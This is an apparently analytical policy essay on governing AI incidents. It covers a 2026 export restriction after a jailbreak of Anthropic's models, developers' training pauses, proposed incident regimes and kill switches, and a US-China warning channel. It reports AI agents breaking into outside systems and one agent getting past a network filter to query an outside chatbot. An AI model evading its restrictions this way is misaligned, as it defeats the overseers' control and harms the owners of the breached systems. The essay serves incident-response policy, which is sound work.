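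Two days later, four House members from both parties asked the Commerce Department for its technical evaluations. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether other available models had the same ability, what criteria would end the restriction and who would decide.

Anthropic disputed the severity of the finding, saying that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It later reported that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it had also shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to the report.

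Officials disagreed. One told Axios that no other model had passed the bar set by Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access, but had dismissed the finding as isolated.

The two sides may have been answering different questions. Anthropic looked at what this jailbreak had produced and said it was nothing special. Officials seem to have worried that a better jailbreak might release abilities the safeguards were holding back. A minor jailbreak is some evidence that a more serious one is possible, but by that argument any jailbreak of a sufficiently capable model would justify withdrawing it, and Anthropic says that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for now.

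### How the restriction ended

On 26 June a second letter let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after about 18 days offline. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and computing power for joint research.

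Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said only that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). That is too vague for another developer to know what it would have to fix.

The order's legal basis is also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had concluded in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A user who sends Fable a question never receives its weights or code. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

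Even if the danger was real, an export rule was a poor way to deal with it. The order restricted users by nationality, so an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak if Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality. In practice, the order also took the models away from the American companies that were using Mythos 5 to fix their own software.

The order may influence companies more than the 18 days suggest. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the House committee that companies that don't follow the scheme now know his office has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution.

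### The pauses that developers chose

Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their own work after their agents broke into outside systems that summer. Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations on 23 July and said on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

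OpenAI went further in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

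These pauses covered training and internal testing, which the June directive did not. The companies could also act on evidence that no official had seen. But the managers who judged the danger also bore the losses from stopping, and they chose when to start again. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident of having additional safeguards, a condition that nobody outside the company can check. A developer that pauses alone may also fall behind its rivals, so leaving the decision to companies works least well when a pause would be long.

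### Three proposals for assigning the decision

| Proposal | Who decides | By when | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ortega's incident regime | A government agency with legal powers | The developer reports within 24 hours; the outline sets no deadline for the agency | The agency has the report, but no containment starts |
| RAND's preparations | Developers, under their own escalation protocols | Each protocol would have to say | Each protocol would have to say |
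| Weekly council | One senior White House official | After each weekly assessment | One person is clearly responsible, but no action follows by default |

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes the strongest legal powers. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system doesn't pose an unacceptable threat. One claim in the case might be that the system can't help someone with technical skills but no security training find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakens a claim in the case would count as an incident.

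The developer must report an incident to a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest. The agency can coordinate emergency containment, investigate the cause with extensive access to the system, and require all relevant developers, not just the one that had the incident, to improve their safeguards.

Ortega's definition would probably have covered the Fable jailbreak if Anthropic's case had claimed that the safeguards would block such requests. Anthropic would then have had to report the jailbreak within a day of learning of it, and officials would have received the company's analysis along with Amazon's. But the proposal covers only systems that are already public, so it would miss most of the 2026 break-ins, which happened during tests. It also gives developers a reason to make vague claims, which are harder for an event to weaken. The agency would have to reject cases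 that contain such claims before release.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, finds no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no common approach to escalation in companies' published safety frameworks. It recommends that developers write escalation protocols, rehearse them regularly and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. It also recommends that governments consider mandatory reporting and set up protected channels for employees.

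This preparation matters because containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. But when each company writes its own protocol, it is unclear who acts if the company hesitates.

A former head of CISA proposed the weekly council in the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). Technical leaders from the developers would meet the government's senior intelligence and security officials to examine incidents, near misses and newly discovered abilities. They would write a classified assessment of the most dangerous plausible explanation, with the evidence for and against it. One White House official would then decide what to do, and could order more government testing, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president.

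The council could start soonest, because it needs no new law or agency. It might also have connected the summer's incidents earlier, provided the developers had noticed them. But the official's listed powers don't include stopping a model, so the official would still need the developer's agreement or a power created for another purpose, such as export control. Weekly meetings are also too slow for an attack in progress, so the council would work best on patterns that build up over weeks, with a duty officer to handle anything faster.

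### Agreeing on responses in advance, and rehearsing them

People can decide faster if they have already agreed what actions would follow, as the working groups in MEWRS would have done. Anthropic has made a narrower promise to begin deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is among the most severe, such as one that attackers are using against a power grid. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

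A written plan may fail in ways that only an exercise reveals. In 2024, CISA ran two tabletop exercises with companies, in which participants talked through an invented AI security incident. It used the exercises to write a voluntary playbook on sharing information, published in January 2025. The playbook is useful, but it doesn't show how fast anyone could stop a runaway agent, and there seems to be no published measurement of that.

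Real events have served as unplanned exercises. Anthropic took two models offline worldwide less than five hours after receiving the June letter, which suggests that a full shutdown is practical. It couldn't restrict the models to a particular group of users, and a rehearsal might have revealed this before an order depended on that ability.

A good exercise would also test decision-making. The organisers could make the usual decision-maker unreachable, include a report that later proves false, and ask participants to lift a restriction as well as impose one. It would be useful to measure how many minutes passed before the agent stopped, how many exposed organisations received a usable warning, and how long it took to reverse a mistaken shutdown.

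### Automatic triggers and human discretion

An automatic trigger takes a fixed action when a fixed condition is met, such as cutting off an agent that logs in to a machine outside its test. It works at night, and nobody has to risk their career by ordering the action. The strongest argument for it is speed, since agents can take thousands of actions before a committee meets. US lawmakers have proposed a related requirement, a "kill switch" that would let developers suspend their models in the face of severe risks (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Somebody would still have to decide when to use the switch.

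Triggers fail when the condition is a poor measure of danger. A rule that withdrew a model whenever someone found a jailbreak would let a competitor or a hostile state take it offline. Anthropic proposes scoring jailbreaks on four criteria instead:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
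- how easily others could find it.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. Anthropic has an interest in criteria that would have kept Fable online, but it is drafting the criteria with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. An outside body could also do the scoring.

The length of an action matters as much as the condition for taking it. In the earlier cost-loss example, a week-long pause cost the developer $100,000 and avoided a $400,000 loss, so the threshold for pausing was a 25% chance of that loss. A one-day pause would cost about $14,000. If analysts could find and close the hole in that day, the threshold would fall to 3.6%. Even if the shorter pause avoided only a quarter of the loss, the threshold would be about 14%, just under the 15% chance that a flagged report was grave.

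Automatic triggers therefore suit short, reversible steps such as saving logs, cutting network access or pausing an agent for a day. A named person should decide on anything longer, by a fixed time and with written reasons. The rule also has to specify what happens if that person does nothing. A test agent can stay paused, because the delay harms few people, but a restriction on a hospital's model, or on a product with hundreds of millions of users, should lapse unless somebody renews it. If the June directive had had a three-day limit of this kind, the Commerce Department would have had to give its reasons by Monday 15 June or let Fable return.

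## Passing warnings between governments

When an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal, the developer and its logs were in the United States. An incident can easily involve more than two countries. Suppose an agent run by a Californian company breaks into a server in Singapore that a German firm uses to schedule insulin deliveries to clinics in Kenya. The developer might have to report the break-in to California or the EU, but neither would have a clear duty to tell the Kenyan health ministry, which may need to find insulin elsewhere by the end of the week.

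A developer can often warn a foreign victim directly, which will usually be faster than going through two governments. This doesn't work if the developer can't identify the victim, or if the victim has no reason to trust an email from a stranger. A company is also badly placed to explain a break-in that looks like the work of a foreign state. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

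### The US-China incident channel

US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical. On 25 September the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due "by November". China's cabinet, the State Council, confirmed the channel and the dialogue the next day, but its announcement used "AI" instead of "SI" and said the exchange was due "in November". Neither announcement defines an incident.

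The channel between the United States and China grew out of trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two countries held their first AI dialogue in September during their regular economic and trade consultations. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News, says Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. Neither man runs a cyber agency or an AI institute, so they would presumably delegate the daily work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

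Bessent said in November that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* differed on which incidents would be serious enough. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant, thought a likely trigger was an agent getting into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one in Australia would fit Triolo's description but might not fit Chan's.

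In Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists what the November US-China talks needed to settle, including which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if one side doesn't report. Someone on the Chinese negotiating side told the account that time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to take up the specifics in November.

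The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told reporters the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the promised exchange between officials, which was separate from the leaders' meeting. On 24 November, Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, still described the exchange as due that month. It is unclear whether it took place, so the channel is best treated as an unproven agreement in principle.

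### What the two governments would have to send

Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin object in the Slovenian newspaper Delo that a government can't pass on an incident it hasn't heard about, and that leading companies in both countries don't supply the information the channel would need.

In the United States, they point to the lack of a federal reporting law. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September commits them to finding and fixing security problems, but not to telling a regulator or meeting a deadline. The government also has limited means of finding problems itself. CAISI has a budget of about $15 million a year, while the UK AI Security Institute has nearly $90 million. Yet American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, and British developers released one.

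Chinese officials have far more power over companies, but Lee and Hedlin describe that power as scattered among the cyberspace regulator, the state planning commission and several ministries. Some of these agencies lack the technical skill to assess an advanced model, and many of the best specialists work in private institutes that can't demand a developer's internal logs. Zhang and colleagues found that China already requires some incident reports, so its problem may be getting those reports to people who can assess them.

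The objection is right about speed, because in most of the 2026 cases the longest delay came before the developer noticed anything, and a line between Washington and Beijing can't shorten that. But a government may also hear of an incident from the victim. If a Chinese hospital found an unfamiliar agent on its server, Chinese officials could ask US officials whether the agent was American, and the US officials could ask developers to search their logs for the hospital's address. That is much easier than looking for unknown break-ins among millions of transcripts. The channel would need to carry questions as well as warnings, but Bessent's description covers only warnings about the sender's own models.

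Triolo thinks the United States and China both need domestic reporting systems before they can agree on a threshold for warning each other about incidents. Lee and Hedlin propose binding rules for testing advanced models in the United States, with outside auditors whom the companies don't choose or pay. In China, they would have the cyberspace regulator set reporting rules and technical bodies develop the tests. These reforms could take years, but each government could name a duty officer in its capital within a few weeks, and the officers would be useful even if most of their early messages were questions.

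### Two treaties that already require notification

For decades, states have had to warn one another about disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents. The treaties that require this would already apply if an AI system helped cause an epidemic or a reactor accident, but they are only analogies for other AI incidents.

| | International Health Regulations | Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident |
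|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 2007, with amendments in 2025 | Since 1986 |
| Trigger | An event that may become an international health emergency | An accident whose radioactive release may cross a border and affect safety in another state |
| Who tells whom | The state tells the World Health Organization (WHO) | The state tells the countries that may be affected and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
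| Contact point | A national office, reachable at all times | A national contact point and an IAEA office, both reachable at all times |
| Deadline | 24 hours after assessing the event | "Forthwith" |
| Verification | The WHO can follow up unofficial reports, and the state must give a first reply within 24 hours | Other states can ask questions, but nobody has a right to inspect |
| A known failure | China's late reply about Wuhan in January 2020 | A radioactive cloud in 2017 that no country reported |

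Under the health regulations, national officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent report. They ask whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the state has 24 hours to notify the WHO. A few diseases, including smallpox, always require notification. A country can therefore take three days to notify the WHO after a report reaches the national government, and the total delay is longer if a local official holds the report back first.

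The WHO can ask the affected state's government to verify a news story or a tip. If the government refuses to cooperate and the danger is great enough, the WHO can share what it knows with other countries. The WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare an international emergency, after consulting the affected state and a committee of experts. The recommendations that come with a declaration aren't binding, and they lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them.

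On 31 December 2019 the WHO's office in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. The WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, after the 24-hour limit for replying. Its expert committee met on 22 and 23 January but was divided over whether to declare an emergency, and the Director-General declared one on 30 January. During the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the WHO had publicly reported Guinea's outbreak by 23 March 2014 but didn't declare an emergency until 8 August, 138 days later, when more than 900 people had died.

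Governments also have reasons not to share warnings. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 to the WHO on 24 November 2021, and within days many governments had restricted travel from southern Africa. If a government reported a runaway agent, foreign customers might similarly stop using models from that country's companies.

The nuclear convention was a response to the Soviet Union's silence about Chernobyl. The reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation on the morning of 28 April, and Moscow announced the accident only that evening. States adopted the convention five months later. They moved quickly partly because the IAEA had published guidelines on the subject in 1985.

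A state that has such an accident must say what happened, when and where. It must then add the likely cause, measurements of the release and the weather data that help other countries work out where the cloud is heading. States may also report accidents with nuclear weapons, but they do not have to.

In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. The amounts there were harmless, but no country had reported a release, and none admitted to one when the IAEA asked. Researchers traced the cloud to the southern Urals. Russia denied that its Mayak nuclear plant was the source, and the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident gave nobody the right to inspect the plant.

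A government that is willing to share a warning can still mislabel it. In June 2008 Slovenia used a form marked as an exercise to tell its neighbours about a real coolant leak at its Krško nuclear plant. No radioactive material escaped, but the mistake is a good reason to rehearse with the forms used for real warnings and to check the status label before sending.

### What AI could borrow

An AI agreement could copy the contact points almost unchanged. It could also copy the short list of screening questions. The eight escalation criteria described earlier need evidence that often only a developer has, whereas a duty officer could answer a few simpler questions on the first day:

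- Has the agent entered a system in another country?
- Is it still running, or could it start again?
- Could the same fault affect other systems abroad?
- Might the other government mistake the event for an attack?

If two answers were yes, the officer would notify the other government within 24 hours. Nobody has tested these questions, and two may be the wrong threshold. A yes to the last question alone might be enough between two nuclear powers.

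The WHO's right to act on unofficial reports would be harder to reproduce for AI, because no international body has a similar role. The United States and China could reproduce part of it by each promising to send a first reply to any enquiry from the other within a day, even if only to say that officials were looking into it.

An AI incident would be much harder to trace to its source than a nuclear accident. Radiation reaches foreign monitors whether or not anyone reports the accident, and its composition gives clues to its source. An agent's traffic may come from rented servers in a third country, and the logs that identify its operator usually belong to a private company. Even OpenAI was slow to connect the attack on Hugging Face with its own test. A government could also attack deliberately and blame a runaway agent.

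The first message can leave the cause open. It could say that an agent at certain addresses may be American, that its developer will shut it down at 14:00, and that both sides should save their logs. If the recipient then saw the traffic stop at 14:00, that would show that the sender had found the right agent and could control it, but not that the intrusion had been an accident.

It also isn't obvious which country should report an incident involving a model whose weights are public. China produces many such models, and if a criminal in Brazil runs one, officials in Beijing may not know about it. The nuclear convention assigns the duty to report to the state with jurisdiction or control over the facility. A similar rule for AI would point to Brazil, while Bessent's wording, which refers to each side's own models, could point to China.

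Governments would limit what they send to protect commercial and military secrets. A notice about an AI model's abilities might help a rival, which a notice about a disease outbreak seldom does. If Washington warned Beijing that a new model could break into a common type of router, Beijing would know where to attack until the manufacturer repaired the flaw. That kind of finding should go to the manufacturer first. An intrusion into the recipient's own systems is easier to report, because the recipient mainly needs times, addresses and account names, some of which are already in its logs. Triolo told VOA that the channel could remain useful during tension, but that its durability would depend on how sensitive information is protected.

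Military systems are the least likely to appear in a report. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not take major military action by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Even a written promise would be hard to check from outside.

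The nuclear convention's approach, an exemption with voluntary notice, is probably the most that governments would accept. It would still be worth having, since a stray military agent is the incident another country is most likely to mistake for an attack. But governments might choose not to give notice. After an explosion at a Russian missile test site killed five nuclear workers in August 2019, several monitoring stations in Russia stopped sending radiation data to the international test-ban organisation.

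Political disputes can also close a working channel. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call between their defence chiefs. A channel run by trade officials might survive a military dispute better, but trade disputes could disrupt it. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Washington issued new limits on remote access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and that two Chinese ministries objected.

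### Emergency contacts and the AI institutes

Chatham House, a London research institute, argues that governments should set up emergency contacts before a crisis, because in a crisis they more often use existing arrangements than create new ones. It recommends preparing draft agreements that states can adopt quickly and setting up private lines between decision-makers. Large international forums can agree on vocabulary and limits that nobody should cross, but they work too slowly for an emergency. The history of the nuclear convention supports preparing drafts early, since the 1985 guidelines existed before anyone needed them.

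The usual model for an emergency line is the Washington–Moscow hotline, set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. It carried typed messages rather than voice calls, which gave each side time to translate and think, and operators tested it every hour. An AI channel could easily copy both features. Written messages also preserve a warning's status label and level of confidence, which can be lost in speech.

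Chatham House also wants teams of technical experts from several countries who could help diagnose and contain an incident. It suggests basing them in the international network of AI safety institutes, because the members already test models together and have agreements with developers. Ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Singapore and Kenya but not China, launched the network in November 2024. It has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which better describes its work comparing testing methods. None of its members has a duty to pass an urgent warning to the others.

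An expanded network would mostly connect allies, who need a hotline less than rivals do. This drawback is smaller than it seems, because the developers in the best-known cases of 2026 were American and the foreign government known to have been affected was Australia's, another founding member. A team of allied experts might help with the next case of that kind, but the US-China channel would still have to deal with the danger LaRoche described.

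The companies would still hold most of the information, so a government without an emergency line to them would have little to tell other governments. Chatham House therefore recommends such lines between developers and their own governments, and along supply chains that include energy and telecommunications companies.

If two countries describe incidents using the 29 criteria in the OECD's common reporting framework, analysts can compare their records and spot a failure that occurs in both. But the framework doesn't provide a duty officer or set a deadline, and filling in all the criteria during a break-in would waste time. Officials could send the essential facts first and complete the full record the following week.

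| Channel | Standing | Can it carry an urgent warning? |
|---|---|---|
| US-China incident channel | Agreed, not known to be working | That is its purpose, but its staff and triggers are unknown |
| National cyber response teams | In operation, mostly voluntary across borders | Yes, for break-ins |
| UN directory of cyber contacts | In operation since 2024, voluntary | Yes, if the contact answers |
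| Network of AI institutes | In operation, voluntary | Only informally, between staff who know one another |
| Allied rapid-response teams | Proposed | Yes, if governments create and staff them |
| OECD reporting framework | Published, voluntary | No, it helps countries compare incidents afterwards |

The cyber contacts are the best existing route for the insulin example. The developer would tell the German firm directly, and the American cyber agency would alert its counterparts in Singapore and Kenya, who could reach the health ministry. Germany belongs to the AI institutes' network through the EU, and the other three countries are members themselves, so their experts could also discuss why the agent broke in. The cyber route would work less well if the agent had deceived its developer without entering anyone's server. A cyber response team might reasonably decide this was outside its job,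 and no other office in those countries would have a clear duty to receive the warning.
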